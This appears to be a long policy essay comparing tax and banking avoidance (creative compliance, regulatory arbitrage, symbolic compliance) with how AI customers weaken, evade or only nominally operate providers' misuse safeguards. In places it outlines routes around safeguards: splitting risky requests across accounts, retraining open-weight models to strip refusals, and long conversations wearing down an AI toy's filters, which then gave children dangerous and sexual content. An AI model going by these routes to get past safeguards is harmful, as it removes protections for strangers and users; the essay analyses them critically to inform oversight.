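The idea of creative compliance assumes that a rule has a purpose both sides understand. Picciotto (2007), in the published version of *Constructing Compliance*, questions this. He argues that people often sincerely disagree about what a rule requires, and that its meaning emerges from dealings between regulators and the people they regulate. Someone the tax office sees as an avoider may honestly believe they are complying.

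His 2004 draft gives the example of the Vestey brothers, whose meat business was based in London. They moved its headquarters to Argentina in 1915 because Britain taxed its residents on their worldwide profits, while an American competitor paid almost no British tax on its large sales in Britain. William Vestey told a royal commission that he only wanted "equality of taxation with the foreigner". After failing to get it, the brothers came back and leased their foreign properties to a British company, which paid the rent to a family trust in Paris.

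The tax authority eventually demanded £4 million, but the House of Lords ruled against it in 1949, partly because the brothers controlled the trust's investments jointly, whereas the law referred to the power of "a person", in the singular. Picciotto thinks Britain had never given an acceptable reason for taxing income that a foreign entity could be said to have earned abroad, so he doesn't see the ruling as a victory for the letter of the law over its spirit. In his view, lawmakers should state the idea of fairness behind a tax, so that people have a chance to agree on its purpose.

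His objection is strongest where a rule's purpose is in dispute, as it was for the Vesteys, and much weaker where people know the purpose and set out to defeat it. One banking lawyer told McBarnet that if a law was inconvenient to a deal, "the lawyer must get round it". The bank that studied the post-Enron rules knew they were meant to put debts back into the accounts.

Both situations can arise with AI safeguards. A provider may think a violence filter protects everyone who reads the output, while an insurer thinks it was never meant for injury claims. Unless the provider explains what the filter is for, the insurer's reading may be as reasonable as the provider's. But a customer that loosens the same filter on a public chatbot just to reduce complaints can hardly claim to have misunderstood it.

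### What creative compliance with AI safeguards would look like

The legal article *When Code Isn't Law* proposes studying software design as one way that groups reduce the burden laws place on them, alongside lobbying and tax avoidance. A customer's choice of AI settings may similarly reduce the work that a provider's rules require.

A customer could describe its use so that it falls into a permitted category. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for example, relies partly on what security professionals say about themselves. An applicant who lies breaks the rules, but a company that does a little security testing might, without lying, describe that work in detail and barely mention the rest of its business. There seems to be no public record of a customer doing this.

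A customer could also divide its high-risk requests among several accounts so that each might stay below the level at which OpenAI warns or cuts off a customer. Attackers already spread their work this way, but they break the rules anyway, so this is evasion rather than creative compliance. Splitting by ordinary customers is, again, only a possibility. It would be hard to distinguish from good practice, since a software company may keep its clients' accounts separate to protect their data.

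The third method is to set a filter at its lowest accepted level. Microsoft lets any customer block only high-severity content, and the guide for insurers recommends doing so, but there are no public figures on how many customers do.

The most informative evidence of how many customers choose that setting without needing it would come from changing the minimum, as Parliament did with the window tax in 1761. Suppose Microsoft required all customers without approval to block medium-severity content as well. Customers that needed the looser setting for their work would presumably apply for an exemption and explain why, while those that had only wanted the least restrictive setting available would mostly move to the new minimum. The test would be imperfect, since some small customers with a real need can't apply and others might leave.

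Providers already combine detailed rules with broader ones, such as Google's Prohibited Use Policy. That policy covers what customers' apps do, so a customer that loosens a filter for convenience complies with both kinds of rule if its app happens to produce nothing forbidden. A provider could also prohibit customers from configuring a safeguard in a way that defeats its purpose, which would make much creative compliance a breach of contract. But the provider would face the same difficulty as the tax authorities, because it would have to tell customers what the purpose was and then be willing to enforce the clause against customers who pay it.

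### How providers differ from tax authorities

A tax authority usually needs new legislation or a court ruling to close a loophole. After the House of Lords decided the Vestey case in 1949, Parliament took until 1969 to close part of the gap that the word "person" had left. An AI provider can rewrite its rules overnight, where its contracts allow, and change the settings for all its customers at once. It can also cut off a customer, which a tax authority can't do to a taxpayer. A clever reading of a provider's rules may therefore stop working as soon as the provider notices it.

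The provider has less reason to act than a tax authority, though, because a tax authority that defeats an avoidance scheme collects more money, while a provider that cuts off a customer loses that customer's fees. The customer may also move to a competitor with lighter rules, which was not an option for a householder in Ludlow. These incentives could lead a provider to tolerate behaviour it has the power to stop.

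Providers also have more discretion than a tax authority, because they write the rules, interpret them and decide on the penalty. A taxpayer can ask a court for an independent reading of the law. An AI customer may be able to sue over its contract, but that helps little if the contract lets the provider change its rules or refuse an exception. The negotiation over meaning that Picciotto describes is easier for large customers, since a small business that can't apply to Microsoft for weaker filters may have nobody to negotiate with.

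Customers also usually have less to gain than taxpayers. Creative compliance can save taxpayers large sums, which pay for the lawyers and accountants who find the loopholes. A customer that weakens a safeguard mostly saves staff time and avoids complaints about blocked answers. For most businesses, that is too little to justify hiring a lawyer to search a usage policy for gaps, but enough reason to choose the easiest setting or leave the alerts unread.

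## Regulatory arbitrage: the same activity under a lighter rule

A customer that finds a safeguard inconvenient may be able to move the same work to another provider or model where the safeguard doesn't apply, instead of using its weakest setting. Lawyers and economists call this regulatory arbitrage and have studied it mainly in tax and banking.

In an abstract posted on TaxProf Blog (*Fleischer*, 2010), the tax scholar Victor Fleischer defines regulatory arbitrage as exploiting a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment. People do this by restructuring the deal to cut regulatory costs "without unduly altering the underlying economics". For example, a bank practises regulatory arbitrage if it reduces the capital it needs by putting the same loans, with the same risk, into a different legal form. If it needs less capital because it has stopped making risky loans, it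 has become safer, as the rule intends.

Regulatory arbitrage changes which rule applies, whereas creative compliance changes how someone meets a rule. The Vestey brothers moved their headquarters to escape British tax, but the companies with orphan subsidiaries stayed under the Companies Act. A customer that sends its requests to another provider comes under that provider's rules, while one that sets Microsoft's violence filter to the minimum is still under Microsoft's. People often combine the two methods, and McBarnet uses "creative compliance" broadly enough to cover some of both.

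Ordinary arbitrage tends to close the gap it exploits. If wheat is cheaper in one town than in another, traders buy it in the first and sell it in the second until the prices meet. In *The Law of Two Prices*, Partnoy (2019) asks whether the same should hold when regulation causes the difference. There is little reason to expect it to, because a bank that moves its loans under a lighter rule leaves the heavier one unchanged, and the gap stays open until a regulator closes it. Fleischer told the US Congress that as long as tax law burdens one financial product and favours a similar one, capital seeps from the overtaxed product "like air from a leaky tire".

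### What a bank saved on 100 million dollars of loans

Banks fund their loans mostly with borrowed money, but regulators make them fund part with capital, which is shareholders' money and takes the first losses. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank needed about $8 million of capital for every $100 million of loans with the standard risk weight that it kept on its balance sheet.

The bank could instead set up a conduit, a separate legal entity that bought the loans. The conduit raised the money by selling short-term debt, called commercial paper, to outside investors. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied these conduits, which owed $1.3 trillion by July 2007. The conduits' assets typically ran for three to five years, while most of their commercial paper fell due within 30 days, so they had to keep selling new debt to repay the old. Investors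 accepted this because the bank promised to repay them if the conduit couldn't.

A bank that guarantees loans still carries their risk, so the guarantee should have cancelled the saving in capital. Regulators required full capital for a credit guarantee, under which the bank paid investors regardless of what happened to the loans, but little or none for a liquidity guarantee, under which the bank paid only if the loans were not in default. The arbitrage depended on creative compliance in how banks defined default. They used slow-moving measures, such as the share of late payments, so the paper almost always fell due before the loans counted as being in default. A liquidity guarantee therefore covered nearly the same losses as a credit guarantee.

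| Where the bank put the $100 million of loans | Charge compared with the balance sheet | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| On its own balance sheet | Full | $8 million |
| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, US rule of 2004 | 10% | $0.8 million |
| The same, most of Europe under the older Basel I rules | None | $0 |
| The same, Europe under the standard method of Basel II | 20% | $1.6 million |
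| In a conduit, Spain and Portugal | Full | $8 million |

American banks also had to hold a minimum of capital against their total assets, whatever the risk. A bank could leave a conduit out of that total if it sold notes that passed the conduit's expected losses to somebody else. Defaults had been rare, so the expected losses were tiny, and the notes came to about 0.1% of conduit assets. By selling about $100,000 of notes, a bank could take $100 million of loans off its balance sheet and still bear nearly all the losses in a crash.

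Acharya and colleagues estimated what the lighter rule was worth. If capital costs five percentage points a year more than short-term debt, $8 million of capital costs an extra $400,000 a year. The few banks that published their income from conduits earned about 0.1% a year, or $100,000 on $100 million. A bank holding the full $8 million of capital against that $100 million would have lost $300,000 a year, so the deal made sense only under the lighter rule.

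On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities, and investors began to refuse new conduit paper. By December the amount outstanding had fallen to $833 billion. Investors with a liquidity guarantee got all their money back. Even counting conduits with weaker guarantees, only 2.5% of the paper defaulted. The banks bore most of the losses. Acharya and colleagues had no data on actual losses, so they assumed that the assets lost between 5% and 15% of their value, which gave an estimate of $68 billion to $204 billion. Citigroup's conduits had owed $93 billion at the start of 2007, slightly more than the bank's $91 billion of core capital.

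Several comparisons suggest that the capital rules drove the growth of conduits. Growth stalled in 2001, when American rule-makers began to reconsider the treatment of conduits after Enron's collapse, and resumed in late 2004, after regulators had made the lighter capital charge permanent. Among 126 large American and European banks, a bank used more liquidity guarantees when it had less equity relative to its assets. Equity had no such link with credit guarantees, which did not reduce the capital a bank had to hold. In Spain and Portugal, where banks had to hold as much capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on their balance sheets, banks did not set up conduits. Two countries are a small sample, but this result is consistent with the other comparisons.

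The capital ratio that regulators watched barely reflected the danger. It compared capital with risk-weighted assets, a total that counts safer assets at less than their full value and left out most of what the conduits held. Conduit use was only weakly linked to that ratio but clearly linked to the simpler ratio of equity to total assets.

### When banks control what regulators measure

In 2007, Germany introduced the Basel II rules, which let a bank choose between two ways of calculating how much capital it had to hold. Under the standard approach, business loans carried a fixed capital charge. Under the model-based approach, the bank estimated the chance that each borrower would default within a year, and a lower estimate let it hold less capital. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) covers 1,603 banks. Only 45 chose the model-based approach, because it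 was expensive to run, but they held about half of the loans.

These 45 banks moved their loans to the new approach in stages, as supervisors approved each model. So for several years, two banks could lend to the same firm and both estimate its chance of default, while only one bank's estimate affected how much capital it had to hold. Behn and colleagues compared such pairs in the same year. The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than the others, which cut the capital required for a loan to a typical borrower by 12.5% to 17.5%.

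In every year from 2008 to 2012, more borrowers defaulted than the lower, model-based estimates implied. Had the formula used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. The banks also charged higher interest on loans under the new approach, 8.8% on average against 7.9%, which suggests they knew the loans were risky.

Behn and colleagues found that banks' estimates became worse at predicting defaults once those estimates determined the cost of lending, even though supervisors had examined the models and banks had to test them every year. The error was larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. Banks did not simply lower their estimates for existing loans when those loans moved to the new approach, and the researchers do not accuse them of fraud.

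AI providers run a similar risk when they rely on what customers report about themselves, as Anthropic and Stability AI partly do. The German supervisors could compare a bank's estimates with later defaults, and researchers could compare them with another bank's estimates for the same firm. But an AI provider usually has no other assessment of its customer to check against, and may never learn about harm that the customer's moderation missed.

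Regulators also have to choose when to measure. A repo is a short-term loan secured by bonds or similar assets, and a bank that cuts its repo borrowing looks less indebted. *Regulatory Incentives and Quarter-End Dynamics in the Repo Market* (Egelhof, Martin and Zinsmeister, 2017) compares banks under two versions of the same rule. Banks from the euro area, Switzerland and Japan reported their ratio of capital to assets for the last day of the quarter, while American and British banks reported mostly daily averages. Its charts, published on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, show euro area and Swiss banks pulling out of the American repo market around the end of each quarter, while other banks changed little. The difference in measurement doesn't explain the Japanese banks, which also reported a single day's ratio but hardly changed their behaviour.

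Munyan (2015) found in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* that non-American banks with relatively little capital removed an average of $170 billion from the repo market before each quarter-end. That was about 10% of the market and more than double the market's fall during the turmoil of 2008. For repos in euros, Bassi, Behn and colleagues used confidential records of individual transactions in *Window dressing of regulatory metrics* to link the drop to banks' incentives to look better on reporting dates.

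Munyan calls this regulatory arbitrage, though it is closer to creative compliance, because a bank that shrinks for one day stays under the same rule. Measuring every day makes the trick much less useful, but it doesn't remove motives that come from other rules. Jaafar (2022), in *Persistency of window dressing practices in the U.S. repo markets*, found that strict application of the newer Basel III rules ended American banks' incentive to improve their capital ratio this way, but that they could still lower their deposit insurance premium by doing it.

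A customer whose moderation Stability AI inspects only once has more freedom than a bank that regulators measure four times a year.

### When the activity leaves the regulated firms

The banks with conduits kept the business and changed its legal form. Sometimes a different firm takes it over instead. In the United States, lenders that take no deposits, known as shadow banks, face lighter regulation than ordinary banks. Their share of new home mortgages nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015.

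Shadow banks grew as regulation became stricter for banks and online lenders made borrowing more convenient. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) separates the two causes using four events that made banking regulation more burdensome, including higher capital requirements and a wave of mortgage lawsuits. Banks shrank most in the places where these events raised the burden most, and shadow banks partly filled the gap. In the paper's model of the market, regulation accounted for roughly 60% of the growth of shadow banks and technology for roughly 30%.

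Shadow banks replaced only some of the lending that regulators discouraged. Whether that was good depends on which loans disappeared and how risky the ones that moved were. A regulator that looked only at banks would see risky lending fall and might think the whole problem had shrunk. Seru (2019), who co-wrote the mortgage study, argues that evaluating a banking rule requires analysing its effects on banks and shadow banks together.

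Regulation can still prevent regulatory arbitrage. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, complains that people now use the term for almost any legal avoidance, which encourages the fatalist view that all rules are futile. The Spanish and Portuguese banks had no conduits because their regulators had closed the gap. Those regulators could set the rule for every bank in their countries, but an AI provider can set rules only for its own customers.

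### Choosing a provider or a cloud by its rules

A customer that can't get Microsoft's approval to turn off Microsoft's violence filter can switch to Google's Gemini models, where the adjustable filters are off by default. Google's built-in protections and use policy would still apply. If the customer's product works equally well on either company's model and its users see the same harmful content, the switch fits Fleischer's definition of regulatory arbitrage. Customers have a similar choice about data retention, because Anthropic stores prompts for its covered models while OpenAI lets some customers avoid storage.

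Customers clearly can move to a provider with lighter rules, but there is little evidence that they do. It is unclear from InfoQ's anonymous account whether the Dutch bank that refused to use Anthropic's models through Microsoft found such a provider or went without. There seems to be no public record of a customer changing providers to escape a safeguard against misuse. Any that have would have no reason to announce it, and could attribute the change to price or quality.

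Choosing among clouds is closer to pure arbitrage because the customer gets the same model from each, but the rules differ less. A customer that moves its Fable traffic from Anthropic to Bedrock is still subject to the classifiers and the storage, and mainly changes who can read the stored prompts. If AWS reviews flagged requests as carefully as Anthropic would, the public loses little, except that patterns across the two clouds become harder to see. The customer may also run an older classifier for a while after Anthropic updates its own. A customer that wants to avoid scrutiny gains little from these differences, so the parallel with the conduits is weak for now. It would become stronger if one cloud negotiated lighter conditions for the same model.

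### Staying on an older model

A customer that objects to Anthropic's 30-day storage requirement can, without breaking any rule, keep using an older model that isn't covered. The older model may work just as well for translation, customer service or sorting documents.

Staying on a less capable model with lighter safeguards resembles arbitrage, but it is usually what the provider intended. If the model can do less damage, the customer has reduced the risk along with the safeguards, as a bank does when it switches to safer loans. It is arbitrage only where the provider has set the threshold in the wrong place. For example, if a model just below the threshold can help with a cyberattack nearly as well as the one just above it, a customer with a risky product could choose the lower model and keep almost all of the danger.

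The boundary can also become outdated. A model that needed expert guidance at release may do much more once customers give it better tools and connect it to other programs, yet its conditions stay the same. A provider can add conditions to an old model or retire it, though either step annoys customers who stayed on it for innocent reasons. As long as providers keep reassessing their older models, this route gives customers the least scope for arbitrage.

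### Running a model without a provider

A customer can avoid every provider's rules by using an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) are published so that anyone can download and run it. The model keeps the refusals it learned in training, but the customer can retrain it to remove them. The developer doesn't see the customer's requests, so it can't monitor them or suspend the customer. Its licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer will rarely find out whether customers comply. Filters and logs exist only if the customer adds them or rents the model from a host that does.

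Until recently, this freedom meant accepting a much weaker model. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a page that tracks 324 open models on one general index, put the best of them nearly ten months behind closed models in December 2024. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. On December 3, 2026, Raschka put the gap at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

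If a provider attaches a new condition to its best model, a customer that objects can expect to find an open-weight model with similar scores about three months later. The delay hardly matters to a company that takes longer than that to approve new software. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, found in September that the best open model was three index points behind the closed leader and cost 60% as much. It judged that either kind of model could handle tasks that take a person less than about eight hours.

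Other measurements suggest a larger gap. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, even by accident, so the private results may be a better guide to how the models perform on a customer's own work. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the best open-weight model matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Providers' safeguards against hacking therefore delay access to the same ability without safeguards for longer than the general index implies, but they do not prevent it.

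This is the strongest of the AI parallels, and it is closer to the growth of shadow banks than to the use of conduits. Suppose the company with the hospital assistant moves from Anthropic to an open-weight model on its own computers. The same pharmacists ask the same questions, and a misuser among them is as dangerous as before. Anthropic would record fewer suspicious requests because it no longer receives the company's traffic. A provider that judged its safeguards by its own misuse figures could conclude that they were working when the misuse had only moved elsewhere, much as banks' official ratios looked stable while their conduits grew.

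The parallel doesn't establish how many customers leave because of safeguards. They could also move to open-weight models because these are cheaper, can be adapted freely, and let sensitive data stay on the customer's own machines. Buchak and colleagues could separate the effect of regulation from that of technology because regulation tightened more in some places than in others. A similar comparison may be possible for AI, since a provider that imposes a condition on one model leaves other models unchanged. A gateway company that routes requests to many providers could check whether customers left the restricted model faster than similar ones, and whether customers with risky products left first. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

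### Why more customers don't switch

Regulatory arbitrage is less common than the savings alone would predict. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) examines what holds companies back. Pollman's summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019), credits Fleischer with identifying five constraints: the law, transaction costs, professional norms, ethics and politics. Pollman adds that companies depend on public acceptance, and that laws come bundled with other laws and with local resources. A firm that moves to a country for its light labour rules also gets that country's courts, taxes and workforce.

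A customer that changes AI providers to escape one safeguard has to replace the rest of the service as well. A hospital software company that leaves Anthropic to avoid data storage also gives up Claude's particular strengths, its contract with Anthropic and months of testing. It has to rewrite its instructions for the new model and persuade the hospitals that the answers are still reliable. If it runs an open-weight model itself, it needs hardware and engineers, and it can no longer point to a provider's safeguards when a hospital asks how it prevents misuse. Switching may well cause more trouble than the safeguard did.

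Software is reducing some of the obstacles to changing AI providers. Gateways like Vercel's let a customer switch with little new code, and a product that already sends requests to several models can move most of its traffic in an afternoon. The remaining obstacles are mostly trust and testing, which matter more to a hospital supplier than to a small company with an entertainment app. The customers who can leave most easily are therefore not a random sample, and they probably include many whose own clients ask few questions about safety.

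Large firms also have an advantage in arbitrage. Only the biggest German banks could afford their own risk models, and they increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks on the standard approach. Fleischer likewise describes how the rich and well-advised avoid burdens that everyone else bears. A large AI customer can negotiate a waiver or build its own system around an open-weight model. A small one is more likely to accept the conditions of whatever service it can afford, though cheap hosting of open-weight models may be narrowing the gap.

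### When switching is ordinary competition

Customers often change suppliers, and people don't normally call it avoidance. A business that leaves a provider because the filters block too many innocent questions gives that provider a reason to improve them. Another business may choose a provider for its better safeguards, for instance to protect children who use the business's app. If every departure counted as arbitrage, providers could treat any complaint about a badly designed safeguard as an attempt to escape it.

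Some legal scholars defend competition between rules in general. Beylin (2020) quotes Erin O'Hara and Larry Ribstein, who argued that letting people choose their legal system may make the law more efficient, if only because inefficient systems end up governing fewer people. Tarko (2019) says theories of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over its regulator, help explain why democracies often adopt inefficient rules. Cauble (2017), in *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies*, concludes that inconsistent rules are not necessarily a problem, even when companies profit from them, as when a financial product counts as debt for tax purposes and as equity for bank regulators. AI providers also write rules with their own business in mind, so a customer that avoids one does not necessarily endanger anybody.

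These arguments work well for safeguards that protect the customer or its users. A school that buys a homework assistant wants a filter that stops sexual content, and it will pay for a good one. Competition also rewards a provider that offers the same protection less intrusively, such as with a classifier that catches misuse without anyone storing the prompts. A customer that moves to that provider gets a better safeguard at no loss to the public.

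Competition works badly for safeguards that protect strangers. A customer gains almost nothing when its provider detects someone preparing a cyberattack on another company, yet it has to put up with blocked requests and stored data. Conduits had the same problem, because each bank kept the profit while the rest of the economy shared the damage when many banks failed together. Capital rules exist because banks would otherwise hold too little capital, and banks free to choose their regulator would presumably favour one that required less. Providers competing for customers likewise have a reason to relax whichever safeguards customers dislike most, whether or not those safeguards work.

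A customer's stated reason for leaving doesn't settle which kind of case it is. If the hospital company leaves because a biology classifier blocks ordinary toxicology questions, its complaint is fair, and a more accurate classifier might have kept it as a customer. But if its new model has no check on questions about pathogens, people outside the hospital have still lost that protection.

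## Symbolic compliance: having the safeguard without using it

A customer that stays with its provider and keeps every default may still leave its alerts unread, or publish a misuse policy that its engineers haven't seen. This is symbolic compliance, in which an organisation has the offices, documents or tools that a rule requires but doesn't change its practice.

The classic explanation comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), in which the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because regulators, investors and the public expect them, whether or not they improve the work. A company with a safety department looks well run, which helps it get loans, licences and customers. If the structure gets in the way of daily work, managers keep it but let the staff carry on as before. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. It lasts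 only if nobody looks closely and people inside and outside the company assume in good faith that the safety department is doing its job.

A company can comply symbolically without being dishonest. The bank that searched the post-Enron rules for exemptions knew it was trying to avoid them, but a hospital software company may sincerely believe that it monitors for misuse, because it bought the tool, put somebody in charge, and can prove that it did both.

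### How visible structures came to count as compliance

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, applied the idea to American employers. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without defining it in detail, and early enforcement was weak, so employers largely had to work out for themselves what compliance meant. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman's study of 346 organisations, traced how employers created equal opportunity offices and written rules against discrimination. Employers could easily show these to a court or government agency, while managers remained free to hire and promote much as before. Edelman still saw some value in them, because the staff of an equal opportunity office may start to press for real change.

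Judges later began to accept the structures as evidence of fair treatment, so employers had in effect helped to set the standard that courts applied to them. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer fair treatment from the existence of a structure, such as a grievance procedure, without examining whether it worked.

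In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec described the financial incentive for symbolic compliance. Under American sentencing guidelines from 1991, a convicted company could get a smaller fine if it had an effective programme to prevent and detect crime. Other areas of law offered similar credit. But a court can't easily distinguish a programme that works from one that only appears to, and a company that gets the same credit for both has little reason to pay for the one that works. Krawiec found little evidence that these programmes reduced wrongdoing. She warned that the credit could even weaken deterrence by lowering the penalty for companies whose programmes are cosmetic.

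AI providers face the same difficulty when they accept a customer's description of its own moderation. Stability AI at least asks for evidence that the customer's methods work before turning off its default safeguards. A provider that asked only whether the customer had a moderation policy would repeat the judges' mistake of treating a policy's existence as evidence that it works.

### Two ways a safeguard can fail

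Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) distinguishes two failures that people often confuse. An organisation may not carry out its policy, or it may carry it out faithfully but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose.

Suppose the hospital software company's monitoring tool flags 200 prompts a week. If nobody opens them, the company hasn't carried out its policy, and the provider could detect this by checking whether anyone opened the alerts. If two employees read every alert, the company would pass that check. But the policy would still achieve nothing if the tool flagged mostly toxicology questions from pharmacists and missed the rare dangerous request. The provider could detect that failure only by testing what the tool catches.

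The second failure is also harder to correct, because the people involved are working hard and have records to prove it. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the safety frameworks that AI developers write for their own models. These frameworks mostly test whether a model stays within limits set by the developer. A developer can fully meet its framework while the deployed product, including its tools and users, remains unsafe.

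A customer that has no way of knowing that its tool doesn't work has bought a bad tool, and this isn't symbolic compliance.

### When compliance structures have an effect

Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly tested which corporate diversity programmes changed who became a manager. For *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), they combined federal workforce data on 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of when each workplace adopted its programmes, so they could compare a workplace before and after it adopted one.

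Programmes that made somebody responsible for results had the broadest effects. After a workplace set up a diversity committee, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by 19%, a black woman by 27% and a black man by 12%. A 27% rise in odds would take a group from 2% of managers to about 2.5%. Diversity training and rating managers on diversity did the least, though training worked better in workplaces that had also made somebody responsible. Companies that set up committees may have been more committed in the first place, and comparing each workplace with its own past only partly corrects for this.

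A customer that trains its staff on AI misuse has probably done less to prevent it than one that makes a named person responsible for unread alerts. The study is only suggestive evidence for this, because diversity and AI misuse are very different problems, but the distinction between teaching everyone and making someone responsible applies to both.

Outside scrutiny also matters. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives some penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) examines whether companies that promised to police themselves in this way followed through, using data on American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Sites were more likely to improve if regulators watched them and their competitors closely,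 and less likely if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment or already had a poor record.

The last result suggests that self-policing works worst for the customers AI providers worry about most. Short and Toffel concluded that self-policing can add to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it.

### Consent banners

The closest precedent in software is the website pop-up that asks visitors whether they accept tracking. European law requires consent for most tracking. Many websites buy the pop-up from a specialist vendor, then choose its wording, buttons and default settings themselves, much as an AI customer configures a provider's safeguard.

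For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues collected the designs of 680 consent pop-ups supplied by the five most popular vendors on the 10,000 most visited websites in the United Kingdom. They checked the designs against three minimum conditions taken from European law: the visitor had to consent by a clear action, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no boxes could be ticked in advance. Only 11.8% met all three. In an experiment with 40 people, removing the refusal button from the first page raised the rate of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, so websites that wanted consent had a reason to leave the button out.

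Later audits tested whether websites respected visitors' cookie choices. *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2020) tested 1,426 websites and found that 141 registered consent before the visitor had chosen anything. *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula et al., 2024) examined about 97,000 websites and found that, among those that let visitors refuse, 65.4% probably collected their data even after they refused. These websites would have passed a check of the design alone because they had a refusal button.

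Nouwens and colleagues suggested that regulators focus on the few vendors that supplied the pop-ups instead of pursuing thousands of websites. An AI provider can similarly influence many customers at once. But researchers could find the bad pop-ups because anyone can visit a website and click on them, whereas nobody outside a customer's company can see whether its staff read their alerts.

### A model of "proxy compliance"

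Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use game theory to explain why an AI company might meet every visible requirement and still do little to prevent harm. Their model has a provider, a customer and a regulator that follows fixed rules, and it runs in three steps:

1. The provider chooses how open its system will be to inspection (t, from 0 to 1) and how much effort to put into preventing harm (e).
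2. The customer sees both choices, decides whether to buy and, if it buys, chooses how closely to monitor the system (m).
3. Harm either happens or doesn't. If it does and there is usable evidence, the regulator penalises the provider.

The chance of harm is θ − e, where θ is the risk if the provider does nothing and e is how much the provider reduces it. The chance of evidence is 1 − exp(−αt − βm), which rises with openness (t) and monitoring (m), and α and β set how much each one helps. Evidence also helps the customer recover some of its loss, but a cost s of switching providers lowers the recoverable share from δ to δ/(1 + s).

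The customer buys only if the provider's openness reaches a floor, t̄, such as the documents that a tender requires. The provider stops exactly at the floor, because more openness would cost money and make a penalty more likely. Its effort to prevent harm is then

e = (λF / k) × (H + Δ)

up to the point where no risk is left. Here λF is the size of the penalty, k is the cost of effort and Δ is the extra exposure that independent auditors create. H is slightly larger than the chance of evidence. This is because a safer system gives the customer less reason to monitor, which further lowers the provider's risk of a penalty and so gives it another reason to make an effort.

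Proxy compliance means that the provider meets the floor but makes less effort than would be best for society. Burnat and Davidson show that this happens when there are no independent auditors, switching is expensive enough and

(λF / k) × (1 − exp(−αt̄)) < the socially best effort.

The left side is the effort the provider would make if the customer didn't monitor at all. Both companies are behaving rationally in that situation. The customer saves the cost of monitoring, since evidence is of little use to a company that can't credibly threaten to leave, and the provider saves effort because it is unlikely to be caught.

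In the worked example, the risk without any effort is 60%, the floor is 0.2 and the other constants are 1. The socially best effort is 0.6, which eliminates the risk.

| Situation | Switching cost | Independent audit | Customer's monitoring | Provider's effort | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching is hard | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Switching is easier | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
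| Switching is easier and auditors have access | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

If switching were free, the same equations would give an effort of about 0.39, still well short of 0.6. Expensive switching therefore makes proxy compliance worse, but the larger cause in this example is that most evidence depends on the provider's cooperation. An audit exposure of about 0.42 would be enough to remove the risk, whatever the cost of switching.

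The result depends heavily on the assumption that the customer can see how much effort the provider makes but bases its decision to buy only on openness. If customers also chose the safer system, the provider would have a commercial reason to prevent harm, even without penalties. The assumption is plausible for a tender that awards points for documents, but much less so for a hospital that tests the product before buying it.

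Burnat and Davidson chose the model's numbers for illustration and haven't tested it on data. The model covers one provider at one moment, so it leaves out competition and reputation, and it also omits deliberate misuse. They suggest comparing similar sectors before and after a change in purchasing requirements, though riskier sectors may also attract stricter requirements. They acknowledge that auditors can add to the problem, because an auditor and the company it audits may both benefit from an inspection that only looks rigorous.

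In their model, the provider does the minimum and the customer monitors it. The roles can also be reversed. A customer that builds a product on the provider's AI model may meet only the provider's visible requirements, while the provider decides how closely to monitor the customer. The prospect of losing the customer's fees weakens the provider's threat to cut the customer off, much as switching costs weaken the customer's threat to leave in the original model.

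### Toys built on models for adults

AI toys are a good test because anyone can buy one and talk to it. Most are stuffed animals or small robots that send a child's words over the internet to a commercial chatbot and speak the reply. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested these toys in November 2025. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore-based toymaker FoloToy, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. Kumma told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches, and discussed sexual topics at length.

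Kumma did have safeguards. When the researchers raised sex, drugs or violence early in a conversation, it tended to give a little information and change the subject. The safeguards broke down in longer conversations, so a toymaker or retailer that asked only a few questions might have thought the bear was safe.

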